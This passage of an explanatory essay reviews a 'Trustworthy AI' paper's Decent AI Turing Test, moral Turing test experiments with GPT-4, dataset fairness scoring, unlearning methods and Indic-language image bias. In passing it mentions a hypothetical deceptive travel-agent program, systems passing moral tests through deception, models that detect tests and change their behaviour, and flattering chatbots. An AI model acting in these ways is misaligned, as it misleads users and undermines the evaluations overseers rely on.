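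Evaluators may also disagree about what is decent. Chaves and Gerosa note that ideas of politeness vary with culture and personality. Cercas Curry and Rieser note that views of sexual harassment vary with culture, age and gender, and cite a survey in which older women and men were less likely to regard catcalling as harassment. A blunt refusal might seem honest to one evaluator and insulting to another, so the same AI could pass the test in one country and fail it in another.

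Even people with similar backgrounds differ. The two annotators in the harassment study were both Western women of about the same age, and they sorted the responses into categories with an agreement of κ = 0.66. This measure is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of responses on which they agreed and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A value of 0.66 means that they got about two thirds of the way from chance to full agreement.

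These disagreements matter because Singh and colleagues define "decent" only by comparison with a decent human. Turing's test can use any human for comparison, but whoever runs the Decent AI Turing Test must already have a standard of decency to choose a decent one. If the organiser picks someone who tells sexist jokes, an AI that tells them too may pass.

It is also unclear how decency relates to trustworthiness. In the abstract, Singh and colleagues list it as one of six issues in trustworthy AI, and in the introduction they say that a trustworthy system has to be decent. Later, they call decent AI "conceptually very different" and say it complements all the characteristics of trustworthy systems. If decency is part of trustworthiness, Tay was untrustworthy by definition, but if it is separate, a system could be as rude as Tay and still be fully trustworthy. Singh and colleagues may mean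 that decency complements the *other* components, which would remove the contradiction.

### Moral Turing tests

Several of these problems had already come up in an older proposal that the tutorial does not cite. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser discussed a Moral Turing Test, in which a judge talks about morality with a hidden human and machine and tries to tell which is which. They hoped the test would avoid arguments about which ethical standard is correct. They also considered giving the judge descriptions of what the human and the machine had done, which would help catch the dishonest travel agent.

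They saw that a machine could fail by behaving better than the human, so they proposed a *comparative* Moral Turing Test, in which the judge says whether one of the two is less moral. The machine passes if it is judged at least as moral as the human. The patient assistant would pass this version.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both kinds of test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They first asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Raters picked the best student answer for each act, and the researchers paired it with GPT-4's first answer, which they limited to 600 characters.

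They then recruited US adults chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 299 completed the survey, and 286 remained after attention checks. The participants first compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. Only seven guessed that some answers came from a non-human source. The researchers then told the participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it.

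In the blind comparison, participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, agreed with them more, and thought their author was the better person. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not differ significantly. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but modest, with a median overall score of −1.4 on a scale from −10 (the computer's answer is better in every pair) to +10 (the student's answer is better in every pair).

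The same GPT-4 answers that passed the comparative test failed the identification test, which more closely resembles the Decent AI Turing Test. Averaged over the ten pairs, participants chose correctly about 71% of the time, and 80.1% of them were right more than half the time. Accuracy ranged from 58% for an act of arson to 82% for a case about trying on a shirt in a shop.

Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, but simpler clues, such as word choice and length, are just as plausible. About 70% of participants mentioned each, and GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. Style may also have influenced the ratings of quality, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response to the experiment, argues. The comparative test has the same problem if its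 judges cannot separate good conduct from good prose.

The experiment differed from the tutorial's proposal. Participants saw the two answers side by side, which probably made identification easier than judging one answer at a time. They could not ask their own questions, nobody had told GPT-4 to imitate a person, and the student authors were not chosen for their decency. But the five conventional cases are close to what the tutorial means by decency because they concern ordinary social behaviour. GPT-4's advantage in quality was smaller on these cases than on the moral offences, and participants identified GPT-4 slightly more often.

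Critics of moral Turing tests object that a system can pass through deception, producing the right words without sound reasoning behind them, and this objection also applies to the comparative version. These critics would rather have developers build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and verify. That is demanding, and applying it to decency would first require a definition of decency, which the tutorial lacks.

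### A defence of the proposal

The best defence of Singh and colleagues' test is that people can often recognise decency without being able to define it. Turing avoided defining thought for a similar reason. Comparing an AI with real people lets evaluators use their everyday judgement, and a diverse panel could show where that judgement varies. The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn makes a related case in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), defending a behavioural test as a good *sufficient* test of whether an AI acts morally. Passing a test that is only sufficient counts in a system's favour, but failing it does not prove that anything is wrong.

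Under this reply, the patient assistant's failure would no longer count against it. But Singh and colleagues would have to weaken their definition, under which the test determines "whether or not" a computer can behave like a decent human. The dishonest travel agent would also remain a problem, because that program passes. To catch it, evaluators would have to examine a record of what the system did as well as what it said. With that change and a comparative pass rule in place of identification, the test would be useful for comparing chatbots, although the organisers would still have to choose the decent humans.

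Other researchers want to move away from imitation altogether. In August 2026, Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues published "The next Turing tests" in the journal *Science*. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge research centre to which one of the co-authors belongs, they think that Turing's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes debates about AI, even though researchers largely stopped using his test years ago. They propose to evaluate AI from three standpoints:

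- **Diversity** concerns whether a system has the right mix of abilities, behaviours and weaknesses for its role.
- **Partnership** concerns whether working with the system empowers people or makes them over-reliant and less skilled.
- **Systemicity** concerns whether using the system benefits society as a whole, including people other than the user.

The first standpoint, applied to decency, would judge an AI by a standard for its particular job instead of comparing it with a single decent human. Chaves and Gerosa observe that flirtation is unacceptable in a tutor but expected of an adult chatbot. The second standpoint would require studies that follow users over time. A courteous assistant that did all of a student's writing might leave the student unable to write, and an evaluator who read only the assistant's answers could not detect this.

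## The four open questions and the authors' later work

"Trustworthy AI" ends with four open questions. Singh and colleagues ask:

1. how to measure the trustworthiness and decency of an AI system automatically
2. how to combine trustworthiness and decency with the system's accuracy
3. how decency relates to the factors that make AI trustworthy and dependable
4. how to "democratize" trustworthy and decent AI

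"Trustworthy AI" states each question in a single line and does not specify what would count as an answer. Singh and Vatsa have since co-written several studies relevant to these questions.

### Measuring trustworthiness

An automatic measure needs a number for each quality and a program to calculate it. It also needs evidence that systems with better scores behave better in use. The Decent AI Turing Test is not automatic, because a person has to judge every answer.

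In their most direct attempt at measurement, Singh and Vatsa rate training data instead of finished systems. In *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms* (2023), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mittal, Thakral and colleagues argue that flaws in data can carry over into systems trained on it. Their rubric gives each dataset three scores.

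The fairness score covers sex (three groups), skin tone (six), ethnicity (nine) and age (ten). For each trait i, the inclusivity r_i is the share of these groups that appear in the dataset. The diversity v_i measures how evenly the images are spread over the groups that do appear:

v_i = −(1 / ln k) Σ_j p_ij ln p_ij

Here k is the number of groups present, and p_ij is the share of images that show group j. The value is 1 when all groups are the same size and approaches 0 as one group takes over. The fairness score is then

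F = Σ_i r_i v_i + l

where l depends on where the labels came from. It is 1 if people described themselves, 0.67 if a classifier assigned the labels, and 0.33 if human annotators went by appearance. The maximum is 5.

Suppose a dataset has 800 photographs of men and 200 of women, with labels supplied by annotators, and records no other trait. The dataset includes two of the three sex groups (the third is "other"), so r is 0.67. The uneven split gives a v of 0.72, and F is about 0.81. Equal numbers of men and women would raise F only to 1.0, because the other three traits would still contribute nothing.

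The privacy score starts at 6 and loses a point for each kind of revealing information in the labels: names, sensitive traits such as race, accessories such as sunglasses, identifying objects such as credit cards, locations, and medical conditions. The compliance score gives one point each for institutional approval, consent from the people in the data, and a way for them to have their data corrected or removed.

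Mittal and colleagues surveyed more than 100 datasets and scored 60, of which 52 contain faces and eight contain chest X-rays. The average was 0.96 out of 5 for fairness and 0.58 out of 3 for compliance. The overall score is the average of the three scores after each is divided by its maximum. The table lists the three face datasets with the highest overall scores and two others.

| Dataset | Fairness (max. 5) | Privacy (max. 6) | Compliance (max. 3) | Overall (max. 1) |
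|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | 1.56 | 5 | 3 | 0.71 |
| IISCIFD | 1.06 | 5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| UTKFace | 2.71 | 5 | 1 | 0.57 |
| FairFace | 2.54 | 5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| DroneSURF | 0.00 | 6 | 1 | 0.44 |

Casual Conversations comes from Facebook, and three of the study's seven authors worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta. But the dataset leads because of its compliance score, which is based on yes-or-no facts that outsiders can check.

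The last two rows are more troubling. DroneSURF holds 411,000 images for detecting and recognising faces. It gets full marks for privacy because the rubric considers only labels, although a face can identify someone without one. Its fairness score is zero because labels are missing, so the score doesn't show that the images are unbalanced. Its overall score nearly matches that of FairFace, which has the second-highest fairness score of all 60 datasets. The rubric therefore measures how creators documented a dataset as much as what the dataset contains.

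The label score is also debatable, because Mittal and colleagues rank classifiers above human annotators for being consistent, and a classifier can be consistently wrong about one group. The networks that Nagpal and colleagues tested, for example, made more errors on Black faces than on white ones.

The rubric is an incomplete answer to the first question. The researchers checked labels and documents by hand, so the scoring is not automatic. They acknowledge that balanced data does not guarantee equal performance. The rubric also has no score for robustness, explainability or decency.

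Other researchers have not settled on a measure either. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two major AI ethics conferences, in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*. They screened 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that engaged closely enough with the concept. Of these, 34 did not explicitly report any attempt to verify or validate trustworthiness, that is, to confirm with evidence that a system has the qualities in question.

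Mehrotra and colleagues also found that researchers confuse trust with trustworthiness. Several papers measured how often people accepted an AI's answers, but a persuasive system that is often wrong would do well on that measure. Only four of the 43 papers discussed robustness as a dimension of trustworthiness, though the review probably understates the work on it because much of that research appears at other conferences.

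*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the job to independent certifiers. It rates ten existing schemes, including the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. None of them requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label is rated "strong" at giving buyers a signal they can use.

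Their proposed certificate would let buyers compare systems on a common standard. It would cover the benefits as well as the harms of systems in use, and would come from a body with no stake in the AI industry. A basic tier would rely on evidence that many developers already collect, and higher tiers would require stronger proof of benefit.

Looking at results in use could catch failures that a dataset score misses. A hospital chatbot might answer every test question correctly and still delay treatment because patients consult it instead of calling a doctor. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that no mature, widely adopted measures of benefit exist. Without them, the basic tier would mostly repackage existing evidence, and the higher tiers would be hard to award. The proposal is right to give up on full automation, because advanced models can increasingly detect tests and change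 their behaviour, so a fixed automatic test becomes less informative as models improve.

### Combining trustworthiness with accuracy

Accuracy and trustworthiness sometimes conflict, such as when a lender has to make more mistakes to approve two groups at the same rate. An answer to the second question needs a rule for such cases. In other cases, developers only need a stricter way of counting correct answers, because a model can score well on ordinary accuracy and still be unreliable, and the paper's definition of dependable AI includes reliability.

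Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

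Small error rates add up quickly. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time, and twenty in a row about 54%. That matters for a program that processes invoices all day with nobody checking.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues accepted an original question only if at least one of five models answered it wrong. Their scoring rule is still a simple way to include reliability in an accuracy figure. Developers could score decency the same way, by provoking a chatbot many times in slightly different words and passing it only if it never replies with an insult.

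Unlearning means removing chosen content from a trained model. This is harder to do without losing performance, because removing one thing tends to damage others. Singh and Vatsa co-wrote two studies of unlearning in text-to-image models in 2025.

In *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) present a method called FADE. A developer might use it to stop a model from drawing golden retrievers while keeping its ability to draw other breeds. FADE first generates pictures of many concepts and finds the concepts whose pictures look most like golden retrievers. It then trains a small set of added parameters to move the output for "golden retriever" away from what it was and towards the output for a neutral concept, while keeping the output for similar breeds the same. In tests on dogs, flowers, birds and other subjects, FADE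 preserved what the model should keep at least 12% better than earlier methods.

The researchers combine the two goals in one score:

ERB = 2 A_er A_adj / (A_er + A_adj + η)

A_er measures how completely the method erases the target, A_adj measures how well the model still draws similar things, and η is a constant. Ignoring η, a method with 100% on A_er but only 20% on A_adj scores 33%, although the plain average of the two is 60%. A method with 80% on both measures scores 80%.

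This does answer the second question, though narrowly, because a method must both remove the target concept and preserve neighbouring ones to score well. But the formula gives the two equal weight. Most people would accept a good deal of damage to neighbouring concepts to remove illegal images completely, but very little to remove a dog breed.

In the other study, *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion*, Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025) examine repeated removals. They point out that data-protection laws should allow creators to have their images removed from a model. Retraining after each request would take too much computing, since training the image model Stable Diffusion took about 250 hours on 256 graphics processors. But removing concepts one after another gradually made the model worse at drawing anything else.

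Their method, DUGE, limits this damage by also training the model on a small stored set of unrelated images and keeping each version of the model close to the previous one. In a user study, it averaged over 95% for unlearning. The experiments covered sequences of three and five removals, while a large company might receive thousands of removal requests. The experiments also removed kinds of objects that a prompt can name, which are easier to define than one person's contribution to the training data.

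### How decency relates to the other factors

The third question depends on the first. To find out how decency affects fairness, for example, researchers would have to vary decency and measure fairness, and they would need a measure of decency to do that. Studies of other pairs of factors, such as robustness and privacy, show what this research could look like. The dataset rubric also shows a conflict between the factors in another pair.

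Mittal and colleagues describe a "fairness-privacy paradox". A developer who wants to know whether a face recognition system fails more often for Black women needs photographs labeled by race and sex, but those labels reveal sensitive information about the people pictured. Leaving the labels out protects these people better, but then nobody can check whether the system treats them fairly.

The same conflict appears in the rubric's scoring. Deleting every demographic label from a dataset gains one privacy point, worth 1/6 on that scale, but reduces the fairness score, F, to zero, a loss of F/5. The overall score therefore rises whenever F is below 5/6, or about 0.83. The average F was 0.96, so the creators of a slightly below-average dataset could raise its overall score by deleting the labels needed to detect unfairness.

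None of the obvious remedies fully works. If creators published statistics for the whole dataset instead of a label for each person, testers could see whether the data is balanced but could not compare error rates between groups. Artificial faces don't fully avoid the problem, because the programs that generate them learn from large collections of real faces, and some have reproduced their training images. Differential privacy can make a system less fair, because it lowers accuracy more for some groups than for others.

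Consent helps more. The people in Casual Conversations agreed to take part and can have their data removed, so testers have permission to use its labels. But the labels still reveal sensitive information, and collecting data with consent is harder than copying photographs from the web.

The rubric study and the unlearning papers contain no comparable analysis of decency. FADE comes closest, because the researchers also tested it on I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. But unlearning removes a kind of image everywhere, while decency depends on context. A nude figure may suit an anatomy lesson but not a children's story.

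Others have studied related qualities under different names. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a survey by Yang Liu and colleagues (2023) that lists adherence to social norms as one dimension of trustworthiness in language models, alongside reliability and fairness. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a possible conflict between pleasantness and reliability, in which chatbots that tell users what they want to hear get better satisfaction ratings but become less reliable.

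Researchers could study this by training versions of a chatbot to be more or less agreeable and comparing how often each corrects users' mistakes. They would have to measure decency separately from flattery.

### Making trustworthy AI widely available

"Democratize" could mean letting more people use trustworthy AI, build it, or have a say in how it works. Singh and colleagues do not specify which. If they mean use, answering the question requires showing that systems work about equally well for people who have little money or speak a less common language.

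*Navigating Text-to-Image Generative Bias across Indic Languages* (Mittal, Sudan and colleagues, 2024) tests how well four text-to-image models handle the languages of India and its neighbours. Singh and Vatsa are again among the authors. The benchmark, IndicTTI, contains 1,000 image descriptions in 27 Indic languages. The authors count 30 because three of the languages appear in two scripts.

A captioning program writes an English caption for each image, and a second program scores the image by how close the caption is to the original English text. The table compares the four models on 40 descriptions that all of them received.

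| Model | Access | English | Average of Indic languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Paid | 65.7 | 52.1 |
| AltDiffusion | Open | 58.2 | 16.0 |
| Midjourney | Paid | 64.3 | 12.2 |
| Stable Diffusion | Open | 64.5 | 7.9 |

Only DALL-E 3, a paid model, performed well on average, and its scores varied widely between languages. It scored 64.2 in Hindi, almost as high as in English, but only 10.9 in Santali, which has 7.3 million native speakers.

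The failures often produced stereotypes. Stable Diffusion drew three men in turbans when given a Punjabi description of a swan, and Midjourney drew stereotypically Indian women when asked in Hindi for a man in a brown jacket. Poor language support is therefore also a fairness problem, because users get a cliché about their own culture instead of the picture they asked for.

These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The Indic descriptions are translations from English, and translation errors may have lowered some scores. Developers could avoid much of the problem by translating each request into English before it reaches the image model. That would not help speakers of languages without good machine translation, who may be the people image models already serve worst.

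A benchmark also cannot give people a say in how AI works. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated the ten governance schemes and found that the people AI affects most had the least influence. The only exception was UNESCO's impact assessment, which consults communities but does not turn their views into measures a certifier could apply.

### How far the paper served as a research agenda

The later studies fit the questions fairly well, but there is little sign that the questions prompted them. The paper does not set out a research programme. Singh's course on dependable AI, which IIT Jodhpur lists for spring 2020, began months before the paper appeared. The IndicTTI study does not include "Trustworthy AI" among its 19 references. The questions are also so broad that almost any later study of fairness, privacy or reliability would address at least one of them.

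The subject became part of the curriculum at IIT Jodhpur, whose *Course Booklet for M.Tech. (AI) and Dual degree M.Tech. (AI) + PhD Programs* (2021) lists "Dependable AI" and blockchain as separate electives. Its goals for graduates include being able to assess how reliable, dependable and trustworthy an AI system is.

Research on bias, privacy and disclosure continued. The rubric study provides part of the common minimum of disclosure that the 2021 paper called for. It expands "datasheets for datasets", a questionnaire for people who publish data. The expanded version includes questions about how reliable the group labels are and what happens to models already trained on a person's data when that person asks for it to be removed. Mittal and colleagues call the unlearning techniques of the time "far from being perfect", and five of the seven later co-wrote the 2025 unlearning papers.

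The later work adds image generators, unlearning and data-protection law to the 2021 list of topics. Richa Singh's undated staff profile at IIT Jodhpur also mentions deepfake detection systems that helped counter misinformation in India's 2024 general elections. Mayank Vatsa's IIT Jodhpur page lists generative AI and a contribution to "Responsible AI for All", a policy from the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog.

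Neither profile mentions blockchain or decency, and the rubric, IndicTTI and unlearning studies are about other topics. Omission from a short profile is weak evidence that a researcher has abandoned a topic. A change of co-authors may partly explain the absence of blockchain, since Ratha worked on the earlier blockchain papers but on none of these four studies. The absence of decency is more surprising because it was the paper's most original idea. None of the four studies tries out the Decent AI Turing Test or proposes a replacement.
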